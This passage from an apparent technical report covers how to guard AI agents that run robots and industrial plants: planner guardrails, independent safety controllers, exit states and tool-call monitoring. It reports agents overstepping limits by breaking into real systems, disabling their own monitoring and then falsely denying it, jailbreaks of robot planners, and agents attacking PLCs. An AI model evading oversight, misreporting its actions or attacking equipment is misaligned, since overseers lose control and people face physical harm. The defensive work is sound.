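The person's own movement accounts for about 60% of the distance in both cases. If the system took another tenth of a second to react, the faster robot would need an extra 0.26 m.

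Engineers therefore have to use the longest possible reaction time, not the average. Bricher and Müller measured their system's reaction time by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. They ran the test for 300 seconds with each algorithm. A certified system would also need an allowance for hardware faults.

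Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a person, but ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body. Companies often meet these limits by running the robot everywhere at the lowest speed that any point in the workspace requires. Bricher and Müller instead used a camera and neural networks to find body parts and adjust the robot's speed to suit the nearest one. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

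### Why the AI's intentions do not matter to these limits

A safety controller applies the separation formula using only the measured distance, the robot's speed, and the reaction and stopping times that engineers have established beforehand, so it does not depend on the AI's commands. If an agent drives the arm towards somebody, the controller brakes when the distance becomes too short, just as it would after a programming mistake. This is a simple form of runtime assurance, with the brakes as the backup controller.

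As with a safety instrumented system, the protection works only if the safety controller, its sensors and its means of stopping the motors are all separate from the agent. If the controller relied on the agent for a person's position, for example, a compromised agent could report that the room was empty.

Another weakness of these limits is that they assume a known tool. Bricher and Müller note that safety assessments typically determine the expected forces and pressures before the company installs the robot. An AI agent might improvise and have the robot pick up an object that nobody assessed. A flat gripper that presses on somebody with 50 newtons over 5 cm² exerts 10 newtons per cm². The same force through a sharp edge of 0.05 cm² exerts 1,000 newtons per cm². A limit on force alone would not distinguish between the two, so the company would have to restrict the robot to objects that the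 assessment covered.

A robot can also stay within limits on speed, distance and force while doing something that makes no sense. For example, a robot at the water works that moves containers of treatment chemicals from a shelf to the dosing pumps could put a container of acid where a different chemical belongs, while moving slowly and staying well away from people. No limit in ISO/TS 15066 would stop it, and the harm would come later, when a pump added the acid to the water.

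Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, call this a failure of decision safety, as opposed to action safety, which covers collisions, joint limits and forces. They argue that a robot needs separate checks for each, because a filter on physical movements cannot detect that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous in a particular situation, and a program that evaluates meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose one gate after the planner to screen plans and another after the motion controller to enforce physical limits. They do not test this architecture, but other researchers have tested guardrails that screen plans.

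### Checking the meaning of a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. The first of RoboGuard's two stages never receives the user's instructions.

In that stage, a separate language model receives a few general rules, a description of the robot, and the robot's current map of its surroundings. In the experiments, the general rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. The model applies these to the people and objects on the map and writes specific rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, it might write that the robot must never go to region 2 because somebody is working there. An ordinary program then checks the plan against the specific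 rules step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces the plan with behaviour that complies.

Researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, each phrased in ten ways. Without the guard, the planner carried out 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests, but 92.3% when a program generated prompts designed to overcome the planner's training. RoboGuard reduced the latter rate to 2.3%, and the robot could still carry out all ten harmless tasks. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could also see the guard's internal state.

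These results are good evidence for placing the check outside the planner, because the planner's own training failed almost completely under attack. They also apply directly to compromised agents, because a planner that follows a hostile prompt has been compromised by manipulated input.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 attempts, but this isn't conclusive because a guard that failed 5% of the time would have a 17% chance of the same result. RoboGuard also adapted to a changing scene in one of these tests, where the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and stopped the approach.

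Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the second stage always enforces the rules it receives. The failures occurred in the first stage, when the language model missed a rule, for instance because it did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The guard also needs an accurate map, so a compromised agent should not be able to edit the map.

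Two other groups have since tested RoboGuard against their own designs, with less favourable results.

| Test of RoboGuard | Harmful plans or commands it let through |
|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, hostile prompts | 2.3% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, attacker sees the guard's internal state | 5.2% |
| Taheri and colleagues, hostile prompts | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues, attacker sees the guard's decisions and rules | 10.0% |
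| Taheri and colleagues, long instructions, mostly mixing safe and harmful steps | 9.3% |
| Obi and colleagues, unsafe commands | 39.0% |

The highest figure comes from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), whose tests include commands that are dangerous because of what they leave out or what they lead to. RoboGuard allowed all ten simulated scenarios in which the robot could finish its task without incident but would leave something dangerous behind, much like the misplaced acid.

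SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The model must consider physical and psychological harm, the robot's own limits, and the consequences of the finished task. A program then matches each hazard to a human-written template that lists the conditions for preventing it. Following fixed rules, SafeGate refuses the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks for help if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise, it approves the command and compiles the conditions into a contract. It checks the plan against this contract, and checks again while the robot moves.

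Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o on its own accepted any of the 100 unsafe commands, but SafeGate accepted 93% of the safe ones, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. For ambiguous commands, the benchmark's correct answer was to ask for more information, which SafeGate did in 28% of cases and GPT-4o in 91%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 simulated scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same.

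This benchmark covered only the decision on the command, before any planning. A compromised planner could turn a harmless command into a harmful plan. SafeGate would then depend on its later checks, which cover only the hazards it found in the original command. RoboGuard has an advantage here because it judges the plan itself.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions that mix harmful and legitimate steps. Its system, RuleGraph, assesses each part in the context of the whole instruction and makes a new plan for the legitimate parts. It plans for each safety rule separately, then combines the plans. A judge checks the results without seeing the planner's explanations, so a persuasive argument cannot make up for an unsafe plan.

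On 97 long instructions, RuleGraph let no harmful outcome through and handled 84% entirely correctly. RoboGuard handled 16% correctly, partly because guards that treat an instruction as a single unit tend to reject the useful steps along with the harmful one. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted to a mistake in the rules its language model had written. One such rule forbade the robot to switch an appliance off, when the danger was leaving it on.

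Each group's system came first on at least one test set that the group had built itself, so the exact rankings deserve some caution. The two later papers also explain RoboGuard's failures differently. Taheri and colleagues found mistakes in the specific rules that its language model wrote, while Obi and colleagues blame its pre-written rules, which did not cover hazards arising from missing information or from the consequences of a task.

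### Writing the rules before the robot runs

One way to catch a language model's mistakes in safety rules is to have it write the rules in advance, so that engineers can review them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*. During the design stage, a language model interprets the machinery standard ISO 13849 and helps turn its requirements into a formula. The running system contains no language model. It finds people in camera images with a small neural network and applies the formula with ordinary code:

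distance ≥ maximum relative speed × reaction time + 1.5 × robot's braking distance

The robot slows down when a person is at a moderate distance and brakes to a stop if the person comes too close. Two identical computer boards do this independently. Each has its own memory and power supply and monitors the other's signals and voltages.

Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the average reaction time was 35 to 40 milliseconds and the longest was 58, in which a person walks about 9 cm. When the researchers deliberately caused faults, the system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38. After the most serious faults, a board took about 40 seconds to restart while the other kept running. A sensor fault took two seconds to detect, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, so safety would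 depend on the other board. Two boards with the same neural network could both fail to recognise the same person.

The formula shows why engineers need to review such rules. With the faster robot from the earlier example and a reaction time of 58 milliseconds, it gives:

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 m

The sum in ISO/TS 15066 gives a separation distance of 0.99 m, even before adding allowances for reach and measurement errors. The person walks 0.64 m while the arm brakes, and the extra half of the braking distance covers only 0.1 m of that. An engineer who noticed this shortfall could correct it with a larger margin.

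Huang and colleagues also tried to recognise out-of-place objects and abnormal behaviour, which is closer to judging meaning. The average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These tests ran on a workstation instead of the robot's boards. The researchers do not claim certification for any part of the system.

### When authorisation ends in the middle of a task

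An operator who suspects that an agent is compromised will want to withdraw its authorisation at once, but the robot may be halfway through a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping midway can create its own risks. Withdrawn authorisation also differs from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe but unauthorised. A safety controller that monitors distance and force would therefore not respond to the withdrawal.

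Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to define approved exit states, which specify how the robot should end its work. Some plants may already have suitable ones in their safety functions, in the positions that valves take when they lose power, or in their use of PackML and ISA-88, which are standards for packaging machines and batch processes. Engineers still need to check that these cover every stage of the robot's task. For the robot that moves chemical containers, the exits might look like this:

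| Stage when authorisation ends | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Stop immediately |
| The robot is carrying a container | Lower it onto the nearest approved tray, then stop |
| The robot has partly connected a hose | Close the valve, undo the connection, then stop |
| The container is in place and connected | Move the arm clear, then stop |

An ordinary program should carry out the exit, since the agent may be the reason for stopping. The program needs its own sensors to detect which stage the robot has reached. If a person steps too close during the exit, the protective stop should take priority, so the gripper must be able to hold the container without power.

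SafeGate is stricter. When its monitor detects a violation, it halts the robot immediately and rejects every later action. A compromised planner then cannot regain control, but the robot also cannot put down what it is holding. A company could combine the two approaches by permanently blocking the agent's commands while a separate program completes the exit.

Gill-Lakhowal also recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator. Cancelling an agent's login may not cancel the movements it has already sent, so a robot with 30 seconds of queued movements could keep moving for that long unless the withdrawal also clears the queue.

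Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests can easily miss a short stage. If a task takes a minute and the exit fails during only two seconds of it, 20 random tests have about a 50% chance of missing the problem, and 100 tests still have a 3% chance. Engineers should therefore also test each stage deliberately. They should limit how long the robot can remain in any stage that has no quick exit, because a compromised agent could otherwise delay its own removal by keeping the robot there.

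## AI agents tested on industrial equipment, and the time left for people to respond

An operator can withdraw an agent's authorisation only after noticing that something is wrong. Whether this happens in time depends on how quickly a capable agent can do harm and how quickly people react. Several groups tested AI agents on real industrial controllers in 2026, but the evidence on people's reaction times comes mostly from surveys.

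### Real controllers and simulated processes

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected real PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to software simulations of four processes, so there were no physical tanks or heaters to damage. An agent received a controller's network address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full. It did not receive the control program or a list of which values in the PLC's memory affected which equipment. It had an hour and up to 100 actions.

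A run counted as a success only if the harmful condition lasted for 30 continuous seconds. A program with fixed rules judged this from the simulation's records, so an agent could not succeed merely by reporting success. The researchers had also checked that each process stayed normal for an hour with no agent connected.

Five models tried every combination of controller and process three times, which made 240 runs.

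| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| It obtained a reading but never changed a value that the control loop used | 5 |
| It changed such a value but did not sustain the harmful condition | 62 |
| It sustained the harmful condition | 75 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while each of the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15 of its runs. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations, but in all three attempts on only nine of them.

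The overall success rate of 31% probably understates what a compromised agent could do with the same controllers. In the 98 earliest failures, the agent could not work out how to communicate with the equipment, but an operator who installs an agent has already set up that communication. Of the 137 runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, 55% succeeded, including 38 of 40 by GPT 5.5.

A plant's own agent would also have better information. Across 90 matched pairs of runs, agents given more detailed process data succeeded after a relevant change 64% of the time, compared with 44% for agents given less detail. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise operators not to give an agent both detailed data and permission to write. However, an agent that supervises a process needs both, so the operator has to limit what it can write.

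These figures measure ability, not inclination, because the researchers had told every agent to cause harm.

### The protection that the agents faced

Each control program contained its own protective logic, but the harmful condition always began before that logic acted.

| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Main protection in the control program | Successes among runs that changed a relevant value |
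|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Drains the tank at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130 °C | Cools the process above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | Drains the tank above 90%, but leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85% while another stays between 45% and 60% | Stops the pumps if an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

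The protection could work as designed and still allow the harm, as with the reactor held just below its trip temperature. The heated tank's protection had a further gap, because it covered the level but not the combination of level and heat.

All of this logic ran inside the same controller that the agent could write to. The tests included no separate safety system, command filter, anomaly detector or human operator, and Zhou and colleagues left testing such defences to later work. The 75 successes are therefore evidence against relying on the controller to protect itself, but they do not show how an independent safety instrumented system would have performed. A float switch at 85% with its own inlet valve would probably have ended every successful run on the single tank.

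The researchers did not measure how long an operator would have had to respond, but their equations allow an estimate. They treat a level above 75% in the single tank as a warning. At the fastest possible rate, the simulated level rises by 4.5 percentage points a second and gets from 75% to 85% in just over two seconds. The harmful condition then had to last for 30 seconds. An alarm at 75%, with its own sensor, would have sounded about half a minute before the run counted as a success. A safety system could easily act in that time, but a person might still be reading the alarm. Most real tanks fill far more slowly. The tank at the water works takes ten minutes to fill from its normal maximum to the rim.

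### From the edge of the network to a robot arm

The consulting company Booz Allen tested a longer route, which began outside the plant's network. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met the objectives of all eight scenarios, and in the last one a model took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figures.

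Firewalls, network segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found ways around them. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a local setting on another device blocked a remote motor start. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the 16 minutes do not include a complete attack on equipment.

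Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers and promoted one in a press release about related research, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. So does Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on such systems, and that three produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. That experiment involved no equipment, and in *PLCBench* many agents with the right access still failed to control the process. The university researchers' results are serious, and they are the better guide to physical harm.

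### People who use AI against real controllers

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. In August 2026, NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies believed the attackers were gathering information and preparing for later disruption. The targets included water, energy, chemical and food companies.

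The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time that such attacks require. The recommended defences are mostly familiar ways to keep intruders out. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, Greig (2026) quotes Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, as saying that many owners do not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside supplier connected them.

Some of the advice on detection would work poorly in a plant that has its own AI agent. The agencies suggest looking for activity at unusual hours and for connections that look like automated scripts rather than human operators. A legitimate agent works at all hours and is automated, so it would match both descriptions every day. The suggestion to look for configuration changes without a matching work order suits agents much better. A plant could check every change its agent makes this way, provided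 the agent cannot write the work orders itself.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In the advisory, people chose the targets. In other incidents, agents did things nobody had asked for. US agencies would call these control incidents.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

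In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents involved computer systems rather than pumps and valves, but both problems could occur in plants. Engineers often test an industrial AI on a simulator before they connect it to equipment, as Yokogawa did. An agent that still treats the plant as a simulation might take risks that would be harmless in a simulator. A physical or network barrier has to separate the test system from the plant, since the agent may be wrong about which one it is operating. An agent told to reduce nuisance alarms might also switch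 off one that matters. Alarm settings and logs therefore belong on a system that the agent can read but not change, and investigators should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

CISA and the NSA led the work on voluntary guidance that urges AI developers to strengthen test environments and stop models from escaping them, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

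### How much one operator can check

Official guidance is to keep a person in the loop, but an agent can easily produce more decisions than one person can review. An agent that proposes a setpoint every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day, which take almost five hours at one minute each. An operator who has approved hundreds of sensible proposals will probably spend less than a minute on the next one, and may miss a subtly harmful command because it looks much like the rest.

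It would make sense to let the agent make small changes within fixed limits and have a person review only changes that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. The reviewer needs information that does not come from the agent, such as a separate program's prediction of the tank level over the next hour. Without it, the reviewer can check only whether the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

Alarms compete for the same attention. The DAICS detector would have required somebody to intervene 5.3 times an hour. Suppose that each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate. One operator would then be busy for 53 minutes of every hour. If alarms arrive at random and the operator deals with them in order, the average waiting time is:

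wait = time per alarm × share of time busy / (2 × share of time free)

= 10 × 0.883 / (2 × 0.117) ≈ 38 minutes

The tank overflows in ten minutes. If better explanations halved the time per alarm to five minutes, the average wait would fall to about two minutes. Cutting the work per alarm can therefore help far more than it appears to. Sorting alarms by the time left before damage would also help, because a slow fall in pH can wait while somebody closes a valve.

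Organisations often take far longer than an hour to discover an intrusion. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 21.5% of respondents had experienced an incident in the past year. They detected 49% of the incidents within 24 hours and contained 55% within 48 hours. Only 12.6% said they could follow every stage of an attack on their control systems. SANS found the largest gaps near the controllers and the process equipment, where the effects of a compromised agent's commands would appear.

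Waiting for approval can also use up the time left to respond. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that, in research for one of the company's products, a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval. The simulated AI attacker took over the office network in six minutes. If the water works needed 45 minutes to approve closing the inlet, the tank would overflow for 35 of those minutes and spill about 1,000 litres. The operator on shift should therefore have the authority to disconnect the agent at once and explain afterwards.

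Operators also need to know the true state of the plant. In one of the Booz Allen tests, a model took over the control room's displays. Proctor warns of the physical equivalent, a process "running in a state nobody in the control room can see". A gauge on the tank, or a display wired directly to a separate sensor, would still work.

### Running the plant without the agent

Disconnecting an agent is useful only if the plant can continue without it. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Since organisations in the 2025 survey failed to contain 45% of incidents within 48 hours, many plants might have to choose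 between running equipment they do not trust and shutting down.

Losing an AI agent is less severe than that, however. When an operator removes an agent that only changes setpoints, the PLCs keep holding the tank level and the pH, and staff need only check the setpoints it left behind. If the agent has also written control programs, the PLCs are suspect too, and staff need to run the plant entirely by hand. A plant can prepare for this by storing approved setpoints and programs where the agent cannot alter them, and practising how to restore them.

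In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security company, objects that the coalition's advice is good but 15 or 20 years late. He says many older systems cannot easily be replaced or isolated without disrupting essential services. Plants with such systems have the most reason to keep an AI agent in an advisory role, since they have the fewest ways to recover from its mistakes.

### Letting a program respond

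A program can respond where people are too slow. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained one on a replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the program receives six counts of network messages. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got, then does nothing, resets one computer, resets one tank process or resets everything. A reset restarts a machine and renews its credentials.

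Against three types of attack, the best version of Le and Stadler's method performed almost as well as one that could see the true state of the network. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that this version's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not test whether the method would work on other networks or against other attacks.

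A compromised agent would probably go unnoticed, because sending a harmful setpoint takes no more network messages than sending a sensible one, and the agent does not need to break into any computer first. To detect it, the program would need other evidence, such as the predicted tank level.

An automatic response can also stop a healthy process. Le and Stadler acknowledge that a reset may temporarily disrupt operations, and they have left operational safety for future work. The basic trade-off is simple. Responding is worthwhile when

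probability of an attack × harm prevented > cost of responding

If a corrupted process does ten times as much harm as a reset, the program should reset the process whenever it estimates the probability of an attack at more than 10%. If its estimates are accurate, nine in ten resets at exactly that threshold will interrupt a plant that was working normally. This may be acceptable for a small tank but not for a hospital's water supply.

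Suspending the agent's write permission usually disrupts a plant much less than restarting the process, so the plant can do it on weaker evidence. If the loss from suspension is only a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, the threshold for acting falls from 10% to 1%. The suspension still has to leave the equipment in a safe state. If the agent had opened the inlet and was about to close it, freezing its commands would let the tank overflow. The program should therefore hand the valve and pump to ordinary control logic, much as a robot needs an approved way to end its task.

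### Watching what the agent does before it sends a command

Plant sensors register a harmful command only after it has begun to affect the process. A monitor on the agent could detect a problem earlier. Agents act by calling tools, which are programs for tasks such as reading a sensor, opening a document or sending a setpoint. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record every call, with its inputs and result.

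*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to detect abnormal behaviour. It divides past sequences of calls into short units that recur in normal work, and a language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. When a new sequence arrives, the system checks whether its units have appeared before in that order and, if so, whether the conditions fit.

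For the tank agent, a normal unit might be reading the pH and then adjusting the acid dosing. Changing the dosing without first reading the pH would fail the check on order. Increasing the acid after a low pH reading would pass that check but fail the check on conditions. The records also contain what the agent read just before it acted, so they could reveal that a dosing change followed a strange instruction in a work order, which a pH sensor can't detect.

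The researchers tested the system on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that handles purchasing requests. Each test set had equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. The table compares the system's F1 score with that of the same language model judging the sequences on its own.

| Language model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: *TraceAegis* | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: *TraceAegis* |
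|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Dividing the sequences into units raised F1 at the clinic from 0.50 to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.76 to 0.97 with DeepSeek-V3.

Liu and colleagues also tried the system on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers disturbed the agent's normal sequence of work in 140 cases, and the system caught 132 of them (94%). This is encouraging because in some of those cases no single step looked malicious. The system also found 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses.

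None of these agents controlled industrial equipment, and a plant would add difficulties. Judging by the published scores, even the best version at the clinic flagged about 3% of normal sequences. At that rate, an agent that made 288 decisions a day would set off roughly ten false alarms daily. An agent that responds to weather, repairs and changing prices may also have a less regular routine than one that fills in purchasing forms. Like a detector trained on plant data, the system would also learn to treat any misbehaviour in its records as normal.

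It would probably also miss slow harm, such as acid dosing that changes in tiny steps, because each step would repeat a sequence the system had seen many times.

The gateway's log is more useful when the plant checks it against other evidence. Each command that reaches a PLC should match a tool call in the log, and each important change should match a work order. A command with no matching call suggests that the agent, or somebody else, has another route to the equipment.
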